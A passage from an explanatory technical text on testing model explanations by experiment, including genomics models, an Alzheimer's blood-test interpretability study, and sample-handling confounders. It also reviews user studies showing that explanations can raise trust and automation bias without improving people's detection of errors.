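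Across the data set, such corrections raised the share of variation the model explained from 41 to 65 per cent. Someone who knows nothing about NAD can test the formula on new mixtures and reject it if the predictions get worse. Rezaei and Krishnan still call the formulas hypotheses rather than established mechanisms, because a formula can predict well for the wrong reason. The formulas also describe what the simple model missed, not why it made a particular prediction.

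## Testing a model's reason by experiment instead of by looking

A biochemist can test a formula about NAD and spermidine by preparing new mixtures, and reject it if it predicts them badly. Reasons given as heat maps or sentences also imply predictions. If a model labels a tissue sample cancerous because of a peak near wavenumber 1,002, removing the peak should lower the model's output, and adding the peak to a healthy spectrum should raise it. A technician can check this by comparing the outputs, without looking at any spectrum.

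Such a reason combines a claim about the model, that it uses the peak, with a claim about the world, that cancerous tissue differs from healthy tissue there. Evidence for one claim may not be evidence for the other. A network may rely on a fault in one hospital's spectrometer to detect cancer, even though the fault has nothing to do with cancer. A peak may also be a real sign of cancer that the model doesn't use. Anyone who can run the model can test the claim about the model on a computer as often as they like, but testing the claim about the world usually requires new measurements.

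### Changing the input and watching the output

For DNA, the standard test is in silico mutagenesis, which means making mutations on a computer. Software replaces one letter of the sequence, runs the model again and records the change:

effect of letter *b* at position *i* = *f*(*x* with *b* at position *i*) − *f*(*x*)

Suppose a model gives a sequence containing GATA a binding score of 0.80. Replacing the G with A, C or T lowers the score to 0.30, 0.25 or 0.35, a drop of 0.50, 0.55 or 0.45. Changing a letter ten places away moves the score by no more than 0.01. These results support the claim that the model uses the GATA motif.

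Each position takes three runs, so testing a window of 20 letters takes 60 runs, and testing all one million letters of AlphaGenome 2's input would take three million. Researchers therefore usually test a short window.

Changing one letter at a time can miss a motif that has a spare copy. If the sequence contains two GATA motifs and either is enough for the prediction, changing any single letter has almost no effect, as when software masks one of two interchangeable peaks. The review *Toward generalizable and interpretable AI in regulatory genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Genetics*) discusses how researchers probe such models. They can remove a whole motif to test whether the prediction depends on it, or insert the motif into random DNA to test whether it is enough. They average the results over many random sequences because any one could contain another motif by chance.

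To find out whether motifs A and B work together, researchers can run four versions of the sequence:

interaction = *f*(both) − *f*(A only) − *f*(B only) + *f*(neither)

If either motif is enough for an output of 1, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If the model needs both, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If A adds 0.3 and B adds 0.2, each whether or not the other is present, the interaction is 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0 = 0. An engineer could use the same calculation for two sensors if there are sensible values to substitute for their readings.

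Nagai and colleagues warn that these tests depend on how well the model generalizes to sequences unlike its training data, so a misleading result may come from the model rather than from the method used to explain it. This matters more when the question is about cells than when it is about the model. If inserting GATA into random DNA raises the output, the test shows how the model responds to that insertion, but a living cell may not respond in the same way.

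### Rebuilding the decision from the named feature

If a model really bases its decisions on one feature, a simple rule that uses only that feature should make nearly the same decisions. Training a simple model to imitate a complex one is a form of distillation. The simple model is often a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …)))

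Suppose an engineer thinks a network's failure warnings depend only on thermal stress. The engineer fits this formula to the network's warnings and gets *w*₀ = −4 and *w*₁ = 0.5. The formula then gives a bearing with a stress of 10 a 73 per cent probability of a warning, and one with a stress of 4 a 12 per cent probability. If the network's warnings on new bearings differ widely from the formula's probabilities, the network must be using something else as well.

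The engineer could instead fit the formula to the actual failures. That would test whether thermal stress predicts failure, but it would not show what the network does, even if the formula were as accurate as the network. Two classifiers that are each right about 80 of 100 bearings may agree on all 100, or on only 60 if they make their mistakes on different bearings.

Close agreement can also mislead when features are correlated. If old bearings always have high thermal stress, a formula based on age could match the outputs of a network that uses stress. The engineer would need cases where only one of the two is high, such as a new bearing that has overheated.

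Gayoso and colleagues, who developed AlphaGenome 2, used distillation for a purpose other than explanation. They trained one network to reproduce the average predictions of eight others on randomly mutated DNA. The new network has the same design as the eight, so it doesn't help explain them, but training on mutated DNA pushed it to match them on sequences beyond the natural genome. Someone distilling a model to explain it could similarly compare the distilled model with the original on altered inputs as well as ordinary ones.

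### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, built a model called Pleiades that reads these fragments along with their methylation, chemical tags on the DNA that help control which genes a cell uses. Pleiades has 7 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens, each representing a DNA letter or a methylation tag.

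To detect Alzheimer's disease, the company used more than 30 billion fragments from 81 people in a University of Oxford study, about half of whom had a diagnosis. Pleiades turned each fragment into an embedding. A second network combined the embeddings within each genome region, then combined the regions into one embedding per person and predicted whether that person had the disease.

In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* investigated how Alzheimer's disease could be diagnosed from the embeddings of the Pleiades model. Earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, so Goodfire expected methylation to matter most. Probes could read both methylation and fragment length from the embeddings, but that did not show which of them affected the diagnosis. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and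 used gradients to measure how much each feature contributed. Nine features accounted for most of the classification performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length.

Fragment length could plausibly carry information about disease. DNA winds around protein spools, each of which holds about 147 letters, or 167 with the stretch linking it to the next spool. Enzymes tend to cut between the spools, so if diseased cells pack their DNA differently, their fragments could differ in length.

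Goodfire also found that the embeddings formed a U-shaped curve ordered by length, and looked for lengths where the curve bent unusually. This adds little support, because Goodfire describes the bending near 167 letters as lowest in one passage and highest in another.

Goodfire next built a logistic regression from fragment length alone. It calculated seven measures, such as the average length and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions. That gave 2,478 candidates for only 81 people, which meant many would separate patients from controls by chance. Goodfire repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept the 11 candidates that were selected at least 90 times. This removes unstable candidates, but it can keep some that reflect a confounder or a chance pattern present across the whole group.

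The stronger test used 25 people from a second cohort, the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing (OPTIMA). Goodfire put methylation and an estimate of which cells the DNA came from through the same selection process:

| Information in the classifier | AUROC in the second cohort | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
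| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the same measure as the AUC in the heart and eye studies. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's disease, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 possible pairs of one patient and one person without the disease. An AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the patient got the higher score in about 122 of those pairs.

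The intervals are wide because each person appears in so many pairs. Moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change 13 pairs and lower the AUROC by 0.08. If the study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95 per cent intervals should contain the true value. The interval for fragment length runs from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect. It also overlaps with the interval for methylation between 0.56 and 0.79, so the data don't firmly establish that length is the better predictor. An interval for the difference between the two AUROCs, calculated on the same 25 people, would be more informative.

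The classifier is also limited evidence about Pleiades, because Goodfire appears to have trained it on the patients' diagnoses rather than on Pleiades' outputs, and reports no measure of how often the classifier and Pleiades agree. Its success suggests that fragment length can predict the disease. The evidence that Pleiades uses length comes from the nine features, which could also encode something correlated with length. A more direct test would be to give Pleiades shortened versions of the same fragments, with the methylation rate unchanged, and check whether its diagnosis changes.

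Goodfire and Prima Mente have an interest in the result, since Goodfire develops the tools that produced the explanation and Prima Mente built the model and obtained the data. Still, Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may track a confounder instead of the disease, and says validation in larger cohorts is under way.

### Whether sample handling could explain the result

If a tube of blood stands too long before processing, white blood cells break down and release their DNA, much of it in long pieces. Suppose a clinic processed patients' samples after six hours and healthy volunteers' samples after one. Fragment length would then predict Alzheimer's disease even if the disease did not affect it. Matching the two groups for age and sex, as the Oxford study did, would not correct for the delay. It is not known whether anything like this happened in these cohorts.

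As a precaution, Goodfire replaced each of a person's measurements with its rank across the regions. Ranking removes a uniform shift but not one that affects some regions more than others. Suppose the average lengths in three regions are 160, 165 and 170 letters, which rank 1, 2 and 3. If poor handling adds 10 letters everywhere, the ranks stay the same. If it adds 12 letters only in the first region, the lengths become 172, 165 and 170, and the ranks become 3, 1 and 2.

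The second cohort also helps, because it differed in age, in the method of diagnosis and possibly in how people collected and sequenced the samples. How much it helps depends on whether a handling artefact could have occurred in both cohorts. By Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if biology is the cause) / (chance of the result if handling is the cause)

Suppose, using made-up percentages, that a biological signal had an 80 per cent chance of succeeding in the second cohort. If both cohorts came from clinics with similar habits, a handling artefact might have a 60 per cent chance, so success would multiply the odds in favour of biology by only about 1.3. If the second cohort came from an unrelated laboratory that randomized processing, the artefact's chance might be 10 per cent, and success would multiply the odds by 8. Both real cohorts were based in Oxford, so the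 evidence may be closer to the first, weaker case.

Goodfire's final classifier had an AUROC of 0.51, close to chance, on a set of people with and without Parkinson's disease. Goodfire concludes from this that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's disease. But a classifier that relied on a difference in how samples were handled would also fail if the Parkinson's samples had no such difference. A fairer comparison would be to process samples from people with Alzheimer's disease, people with Parkinson's disease and healthy people together in random order.

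A laboratory could test the handling explanation by dividing each person's blood among three tubes, processing them after one, six and 24 hours, and running the classifier on each. The person's disease is the same in all three tubes, so if the score rises with the delay, handling can affect the diagnosis, and the laboratory can set a maximum waiting time. If the score stays the same, the laboratory can rule out delay, but not other differences in handling.

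### Models that learned the laboratory

An early warning came from a study of mass spectra of blood serum, which record the masses of the molecules in a sample. Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues (2002), in *Use of proteomic patterns in serum to identify ovarian cancer*, trained a program to find patterns in these spectra. On new samples, the program correctly classified all 50 from people with cancer and 63 of 66 from people without it, though nobody had identified the proteins that produced the patterns.

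Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004), in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*, compared three sets of spectra from the same research group. Patterns that separated cancers from controls in one set failed in the others. In one set, they could distinguish cancers from controls using parts of the spectrum that contained only noise, which suggested that the laboratory had processed the two groups differently. In another set, the procedure seemed to have changed partway through. They concluded that much of the apparent signal could come from sample processing.

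They did not prove that the original program relied on processing, but their noise test is easy to copy. A chemist can train a second classifier on data that should contain no biological information, such as an empty part of each spectrum or the date and waiting time of each sample. If that classifier predicts the diagnosis well, the data contain a confounder that the main model could also have learned.

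A more certain case is McAnany and colleagues' fruit-fly model, which had learned the cutting bias of the ATAC-seq enzyme along with the biology. The team used a second model, trained on closed DNA, to identify and remove the bias. Nagai and colleagues say that such corrections are partial and that many other differences between laboratory methods remain poorly understood.

New instruments can provide a similar test. Suppose a hospital measures the same 20 tissue samples on two spectrometers, and the model's average cancer score is 0.71 on one and 0.34 on the other. The tissue is the same, so the difference must come from the measurement. The hospital can run this test without knowing which feature of the spectrum caused the difference.

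If the samples no longer exist, the next best test is to train the model on data from some instruments or sites and evaluate it on data from another. This works only if the existing data include both sick and healthy people at each site. If every cancer sample came from hospital A and every healthy one from hospital B, no analysis of those data can separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the hospital.

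### Checking DNA models against measured effects

Geneticists can test DNA models against natural experiments, because people differ at millions of places in the genome. If people with an A at some position produce less of a protein's RNA than people with a G, a model should predict a drop when software changes the G to an A. The usual score is:

score = ln(predicted expression with the new letter / predicted expression with the original letter)

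If the predicted expression falls from 200 to 150, the score is ln(0.75) = −0.29.

Natural experiments are imperfect because people inherit neighbouring variants together. One variant may change the gene while another only accompanies it, so researchers use statistical methods to estimate which is the cause. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, tested the first AlphaGenome on 17,675 combinations of variant, gene and tissue that had passed such an analysis. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.50. It fell to 0.10 when they compared only the sizes of the effects and ignored their direction.

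AlphaGenome was therefore much better at predicting whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's activity than at predicting by how much. If in silico mutagenesis gives one letter an effect of −0.6 and another −0.3, the model's output depends more on the first letter, but the first letter may not matter more in a cell.

Avsec and colleagues also examined mutations that switch on TAL1, a gene involved in a form of leukaemia. For one insertion about 7,500 letters from the gene, AlphaGenome predicted a rise in TAL1 activity. In silico mutagenesis showed that the prediction depended on a motif for the protein MYB, which the insertion had created. Earlier laboratory work had identified the same motif, so the comparison tests the model's reason as well as its prediction. But the researchers knew the answer in advance, and a known mechanism is easier to recognize than a new one.

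AlphaGenome 2, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, does better on measurements from individual cell types. According to Gayoso and colleagues, it doubled the recall of causal variants at 90 per cent precision. If an earlier model had flagged 10 of 100 causal variants with about one false alarm (made-up numbers), the new one would flag 20 with about two. With either model, a flag would be good evidence that a variant is causal, but an unflagged variant could still be causal.

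Every source of measured effects has gaps. As Gayoso and colleagues explain, studies of natural variation have little power to detect the effects of rare variants and cover only the tissues that researchers can easily collect. Reporter assays measure thousands of made-to-order sequences at once by attaching each to a gene whose activity is easy to measure, but they take the sequence out of its normal surroundings. Editing the genome of a living cell keeps those surroundings but works only at a limited number of sites and in a limited number of cell types.

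The problem with reporter assays affects a recent criticism of the first AlphaGenome. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026) compares the model's scores with reporter measurements of 20,549 variants in 15 stretches of DNA. Near the start of a gene, the predicted effects usually varied more than the measured ones, at one site 5.8 times as much. Far from the gene, the predicted effects varied much less than the measured ones, at one site only 0.03 times as much. Ranking all the variants together by the size of their scores gave an AUC of about 0.56 for picking out those with a measurable effect.

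The result for distant DNA is hard to interpret. One of the stretches lies about 123,000 letters from the gene it controls, but a reporter assay tests it away from that position. If a variant affected the reporter strongly but the distant gene only weakly, which is possible, AlphaGenome's small score would be correct. The paper acknowledges that reporter activity may not match the effect on the native gene.

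Comparisons within one stretch of DNA avoid the problem of scale but still show only modest agreement, with rank correlations from −0.02 to 0.52. In the control region of the gene TERT, the mutation with the strongest measured effect is a well-known driver of cancer. It ranked 14th of 777 in AlphaGenome's scores, so a biologist who tested only the top 10 would have missed it.

The paper also reports an error that a person would struggle to spot by eye. Its author gave AlphaGenome a position from an older map of the genome, 115 letters away from the right one, along with a reference letter that does not occur at that position. AlphaGenome returned a score without warning. A program can catch this mistake by comparing the stated letter with the genome before every run. The author's check found no mismatches among the 20,549 variants.

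### Running the physical experiment

In *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) edited DNA in living cells. They used AlphaGenome to score changes in and around RHD, the gene that makes a person's blood group Rh-positive. They then chose one site where the model predicted a large drop in the gene's activity and another, only 12 letters away, where it predicted a small drop.

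The researchers edited the two sites in separate batches of blood-derived cells, using a protein that converts one DNA letter into another without cutting both strands. They then measured the gene's RNA and the amount of RHD protein on the cell surface. Editing the high-scoring site lowered both, while editing the low-scoring site had a much smaller effect.

Comparing neighbouring sites makes general damage from editing a less likely explanation for the drop in RHD activity. But the editing protein also changed nearby letters at the high-scoring site. AlphaGenome predicted that these extra changes would lower RHD activity too, so the drop agrees with the model's predictions but can't be attributed to one letter. Two sites are also too few to estimate how often the predictions are right.

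A correct prediction does not show that the reason given for it is correct. Suppose a biologist infers from an attribution map that an edit lowers RHD activity by destroying a certain protein's binding site. Activity would also drop if the edit made the RNA less stable. To test the binding-site explanation, the biologist could remove the protein from the cells and repeat the edit. If the loss of binding caused the drop, the edit should now make little difference. The most useful experiment is one whose result depends on whether the stated reason or its main rival is correct.

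### Cost, scarce samples and many weak signals

A model can score changes to DNA far faster than a laboratory can make them. Nagai and colleagues note that experiments can still change DNA densely enough to reveal its rules only at single sites or small groups of sites, while genome-wide measurements record mostly natural sequences. They propose choosing each new experiment to fill gaps in the model, then updating the model with the result. This uses the budget better, but a model's uncertainty is not always a good guide. A model may be very uncertain about a long run of one DNA letter, yet testing that run may teach biologists little about how genes work.

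The same DNA can also behave differently in a neuron and a blood cell, because the two contain different proteins. If an edit has no effect in blood cells, the model's reason could still be right for neurons, which are much harder to obtain from living people.

For medical tests, patients are often the scarcest resource. An interval's width shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of people. Goodfire's interval for fragment length was 0.39 wide with 25 people, so narrowing it to 0.10 would take about (0.39 / 0.10)² = 15 times as many, or 380 people. Each would need a reliable diagnosis and a carefully handled blood sample. For a rare disease, a hospital might need decades to find that many.

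Some models may not have a reason short enough to test this way. Suppose a diagnosis depends on the sum of 400 weak signals, each of which moves the score by 0.01. On a computer, a researcher can remove each signal and measure its effect exactly, because the model gives the same output every time. In the laboratory, a single measurement might have a random error of 0.1, ten times the effect. Averaging *n* independent measurements divides the error by √*n*, so reducing it to 0.005, half the effect, takes (0.1 / 0.005)² = 400 measurements. Testing all 400 signals would take 160,000 measurements, plus controls.

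The researcher could instead change 100 signals at once. If their effects add up, the total effect would be 1.0, which one measurement might detect. But the result would apply only to the group, so 30 of the 100 signals could be artefacts without anyone noticing.

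## Whether explanations help overseers catch errors

An explanation can be true without helping the person who reads it. Suppose experiments have confirmed that a model judges bearings by their thermal stress. An engineer who sees the stress figure beside every output may catch more of the model's mistakes, or may find the outputs more convincing and accept more of them, including wrong ones. Researchers have to test people as well as models to find out which happens.

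### Trust can rise while error detection falls

Researchers measure understanding, trust and error detection in these tests. They check understanding by asking people how the model works, for example whether it uses a bearing's age. A stricter test is whether people can predict the model's output for a new bearing, or how the output would change if the stress fell by half. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the model, which researchers measure with questionnaires or by counting how often people accept its outputs. Error detection is the share of wrong outputs that a person rejects. This share means little without the share of correct outputs the person accepts, because someone who rejects every output will also reject all the wrong ones.

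An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and damage another. Suppose a model declares 100 bearings safe, but 20 of them are about to fail. An engineer decides which bearings to inspect anyway (made-up numbers):

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All-clears accepted, out of 100 | 72 | 94 |
| Right all-clears accepted, out of 80 | 64 | 78 |
| Wrong all-clears rejected, out of 20 | 12 | 4 |
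| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 76 | 82 |

Trust and the number of correct decisions have both risen, but the engineer now catches only 4 of the 20 failing bearings, down from 12. If a missed failure costs as much as ten needless inspections, the total cost rises from the equivalent of 96 inspections (8 × 10 + 16) to 162 (16 × 10 + 2).

The engineer has not become worse at telling good all-clears from bad ones. Psychologists measure that ability with a number called *d*′:

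*d*′ = *z*(share of wrong outputs rejected) − *z*(share of right outputs rejected)

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. Without the explanation, *d*′ is *z*(0.60) − *z*(0.20) = 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09. With it, *d*′ is *z*(0.20) − *z*(0.025) = −0.84 + 1.96 = 1.12. A helpful explanation would raise *d*′, but this one has hardly changed the engineer's ability to tell errors from correct outputs and has made the engineer more willing to accept whatever the model says.

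### Controlled studies of heart and brain recordings

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, gave 20 ECGs to 44 cardiology residents and specialists, with diagnoses from a simulated AI that was right about 14 of them. One group of 21 readers wrote down a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis, and then saw a written explanation, with a chance to revise after each step. The other 23 saw the AI's diagnosis from the start and the explanation afterwards. Their average accuracy was:

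| What the readers had seen | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| ECG only | 45% | 66% |
| ECG, then the AI's diagnosis | 63% | 68% |
| ECG, then the AI's diagnosis, then the explanation | 67% | 69% |
| ECG and the AI's diagnosis together | 83% | 82% |
| ECG and the AI's diagnosis together, then the explanation | 82% | 82% |

The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. But among readers who had made their own diagnosis first, explanations increased automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice. The team measured this with the cases where the reader's first diagnosis was right and the AI's was wrong:

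share kept = right diagnoses kept / (right diagnoses kept + right diagnoses abandoned)

This share was significantly lower with explanations. Readers whose first diagnosis was wrong also switched to the AI's correct one more often. As with the bearings, people accepted more of the AI's advice, both correct and incorrect.

A cardiologist wrote the explanations and made 40 per cent of them wrong or not fully relevant, but the readers believed that the AI had produced them. The study therefore shows how doctors react to a medical argument attached to AI advice, which may differ from how they react to an attribution map. Because the readers saw the explanation last, some of the changes may have come from having another chance to think.

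Showing readers the AI's diagnosis from the start made a much bigger difference. They got about 16.4 of the 20 cases right. Even if they accepted all 14 of the AI's correct diagnoses, they must have corrected at least 2.4 of its six errors on average. This is surprising because people often assume that committing to an answer first protects against automation bias. The two groups were different people, but the team assigned them at random and balanced the groups for expertise.

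The same paper includes an experiment with 12 radiologists and 240 knee scans, in which real Grad-CAM heat maps accompanied some of the simulated AI's advice. Among radiologists who gave their own diagnosis first, the less specialized were 84 per cent accurate with the advice alone and 73 per cent when it came with a heat map. Subspecialists' accuracy was 85 per cent without a heat map and 80 per cent with one. With so few radiologists, these differences were not statistically significant, but automation bias was significantly higher with heat maps.

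Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) got a more encouraging result in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, a study of electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. Their model classifies a recording by comparing it with stored examples and shows the user a similar one as its explanation. Eight people with medical backgrounds, none of them EEG experts, sorted 100 recordings into six categories, once with the model and once without, two weeks apart. Their average accuracy was 47 per cent without the model and 71 per cent with it.

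Nobody used the model without its explanation, so the improvement could have come entirely from its predictions. Overall accuracy also doesn't show how people responded when the model was wrong. They may have had few chances to catch an error, because the team chose recordings on which experts strongly agreed, and these are probably easier for a model too.

AI advice can help without an explanation. In *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026), six cardiologists got better at detecting heart-muscle disease on ECGs once they could see a model's probability score and suggested diagnosis. A three-way comparison can separate the effect of the advice from that of the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes one with 35 neurosurgeons. They were 82.5 per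 cent accurate alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with a saliency map as well. The prediction alone accounted for 5.2 of the 6.0 percentage points gained, but a comparison of only the first and last figures would have credited explainable AI with the whole gain. Of the decisions that the neurosurgeons changed because of the explanation, 31 per cent were changes for the worse or otherwise incorrect.

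Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026), in *From signal to bedside*, call for randomized ECG studies of this kind. The studies would compare AI alone with AI plus an explanation and record how often clinicians override errors. They wrote in June 2026 that researchers had not yet adequately addressed these questions. For spectra, Blake and colleagues leave user studies of Spec-ReX to future work.

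### What ratings can and cannot show

Many researchers ask clinicians what they think of an explanation instead of testing the clinicians' decisions, and some do neither. *ECG-XPLAIM* cites a review of explainable AI in cardiology in which 11 per cent of the studies involved clinicians as experts and 43 per cent did not assess the quality of their explanations.

In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports that a language model had written from SHAP scores for normal and abnormal heartbeats. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the model, and nine would have been comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid. The cardiologists rated their agreement with five statements. Such ratings can reasonably show whether they liked the reports, but a report that increased trust in every output, including wrong ones, would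 be rated just as highly.

An explanation can even be rated lower for revealing a flaw in the model. *UniCoMTE* (Li, Sencan and colleagues, 2025) explains an ECG model's diagnosis with a counterfactual, an altered recording that would have led to a different diagnosis. Its program replaces segments of an abnormal ECG with segments from another patient's until the model classifies it as normal, which takes 2.93 segments on average. Medical experts rated the results 3.69 out of 5 on average for making the diagnostic criteria clearer.

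The experts rated two explanations of sinus bradycardia, an abnormally slow heartbeat, as misleading because the heart rate in the altered recording was still about 50 beats per minute. These explanations were poor medical lessons, but they could reveal something an overseer would want to know. If the model did change its answer while the heart rate stayed at about 50, it was not relying on heart rate as a cardiologist would. Li and colleagues attribute many such failures to inconsistent labels in the data, which an overseer would also want to know about.

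Clinicians are not always enthusiastic about explanations. Riek, Gokhale and colleagues had three clinicians review saliency maps for 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain (*Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification*). Bhardwaj and colleagues report that the average usefulness rating was about 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3. The review *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* reports that clinicians tend to treat such maps as reassurance and seldom change their decisions because of them. This reassurance could make it harder for clinicians to question a wrong output.

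*Painting the Black Box White* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) also involved 44 ECG readers, probably the same ones. Their trust and how highly they rated the explanations were both correlated with a tendency to leave the decision to the machine. This doesn't show that good explanations cause people to defer, but it is a reason not to treat high ratings as evidence of careful oversight.

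In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, an interview study with 23 clinicians in England, participants valued explainability but did not consider it essential as long as the system was accurate. Relying on accuracy is sensible when a system has a good record on similar patients, but it doesn't help a clinician decide whether the system is wrong about a particular patient.

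### Two analysts and twenty wind turbines

There is less evidence from industry. Müller (2025), in *Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, studied systems in use in a cloud-computing environment and listed the role of human operators among the topics that researchers have neglected. Faults are also rare, which makes it hard to measure how well people catch them. Risca, Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus*, describe a system that approximates the combined output of several fault detectors with readable sensor rules that analysts can edit. They evaluated it on 260,000 industrial events that included only three anomalous episodes, so an analyst's detection rate on this data could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent.

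Field work can at least show what operators do with explanations. For the MIT doctoral thesis *Systems for Usable Machine Learning*, Zytek (2025) worked for several years with three data analysts at Iberdrola, a renewable energy company. Their models predicted up to 30 days ahead whether a wind turbine's brake pads would fail. The models used about 300 features, such as the average or maximum of a sensor's readings over a period. For an inspection, someone has to climb the turbine, which is expensive and can be dangerous.

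The analysts first wanted a quick way to see which turbines the models predicted would fail, and when. They also asked to compare different turbines at the same moment, and to click on a feature to see how the model used it. Zytek added all of these to the displays.

Two of the analysts then spent 40 minutes with historical data from 20 turbines. They spent the most time on the summary of predictions and on a display of how much each feature contributed to a single prediction. They gave these two displays and an overview of the model the highest rating for usefulness. They spent much less time on displays that compared predictions over time, which Zytek had expected to be popular, and one analyst did not use the comparison page. They rarely searched for particular features.

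Some explanations confused the analysts. Features calculated from the same sensor could affect a prediction very differently. For example, a turbine's average vibration might seem to lower the risk of failure while its maximum vibration raised it. The analysts asked to see the original signals, and wanted to know how uncertain the predictions were and why. They were also surprised that the models predicted failure for some turbines and then predicted normal operation for a later date.

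Neither analyst found enough reason in the displays to send an urgent alert. One would have left the explanations out of reports to the maintenance engineers until there was more trust in the model. The other would have included the turbines at risk, the components involved and a comparison with other turbines. Zytek had hoped the displays would help find the causes of predicted failures, but the analysts mostly used them to check the model. That use suits an overseer, though it may require different displays, such as the original signals.

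The analysts concentrated on turbines that the models predicted would fail. Excluding one turbine that they may have used for practice, they spent 17 minutes on explanations for these turbines and 1.33 minutes on those for the others. This makes sense when time is short, but when a model misses a failure, it classes the turbine as healthy. Explanations that people open only after an alarm can therefore help them reject false alarms but not find missed failures.

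The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the explanations improved the analysts' decisions. Zytek points out that counting failures might not show this even in a full deployment, because brake pads fail only about once a month across all the turbines. Zytek instead proposes measuring the share of alerts that the maintenance engineers consider worth investigating. This would be much faster, but it would miss failures for which nobody sent an alert.

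### When language models stand in for people

Two recent studies tested written explanations of forecasts on language models instead of people. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used a model that predicted a French household's weekly electricity use, mainly from its use in the previous seven weeks. The language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the forecasting model's SHAP scores into short explanations, then acted as the readers and made 2,730 judgements.

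In one experiment, participants estimated how far off each forecast was by choosing one of four ranges. They were right 41.7 per cent of the time with the SHAP scores and error statistics alone, and 39.2 per cent when they also had the written explanation. In another, they predicted whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same after a change to the input. They were right 53.3 per cent of the time without the written explanation and 57.9 per cent with it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

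Lukassen and colleagues also tried a placebo, an explanation written for a different week. Accuracy was 45.0 per cent with no text, 47.9 per cent with the right text and 45.8 per cent with the placebo. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 respectively. They conclude that the text acts as a cue for trust regardless of its content. The evidence for this is modest, because confidence rose by only about 0.1 and the placebo's effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

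Their last experiment is more worrying. They altered the previous weeks' readings so that electricity use looked too low in the cold season and too high in the warm season, which made the forecasts unreliable. The judges had to say which forecasts to rely on:

| | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable forecasts flagged | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Reliable forecasts wrongly flagged | 5.0% | 1.7% |

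Lukassen and colleagues interpret this as a reduced ability to detect unreliable forecasts. But *d*′ is about 1.1 in both columns, as it was for the engineer with the bearings. The text seems to have made the judges more reluctant to flag any forecast, without making them much worse at telling good forecasts from bad. This is still harmful because they missed more bad forecasts, but an organization might be able to offset the reluctance by asking reviewers to flag forecasts on weaker suspicion. That would not help if reviewers could no longer tell good forecasts from bad.

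These results are direct evidence only about GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. They only suggest a hypothesis about people. Lukassen and colleagues think people may be even more easily swayed by fluent text, which is plausible, but people may also know things that are not in the prompt, such as whether the family was away in January.

The second study, *From Plots to Words* (Keleşoğlu, Sobczak and Domańska, 2026), describes a system that explains forecasts of demand in a cluster of 11,702 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. It is meant as a basis for tools for blind and partially sighted operators, who can't use a dashboard of plots. GPT-5.4 judged the system's answers to 30 questions, scoring most criteria out of 5. The overall score was 2.69 when the system had only the forecast numbers, 3.29 when it also had plots,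 and 3.56 when it had SHAP scores and estimates of uncertainty as well.

The comparison favours the fuller versions. A smaller language model wrote the answers for the simplest version, so some of the improvement from that version to the next may have come from using a larger model. The overall score also gives extra weight to whether an answer refers to the forecasting model's behaviour, and only the fullest version had direct information about that. GPT-5.4 found unsupported or unrealistic claims in 27 of the fullest version's 30 answers. Keleşoğlu and colleagues say that a language model can't replace human judges, and they plan to test the system with blind and partially sighted people. Those users would have particular trouble catching a false claim because they could not compare it with the plot.

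### Experts, novices and training

An expert knows enough to question an explanation but may also read a familiar pattern into it. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of a heat map that highlights the ST segment of an ECG in a patient whose heart muscle isn't getting enough blood. Cardiologists look there themselves, so the map is convincing whether or not the model used that segment. Researchers make a similar mistake when they read meaning into the distances in t-SNE maps.

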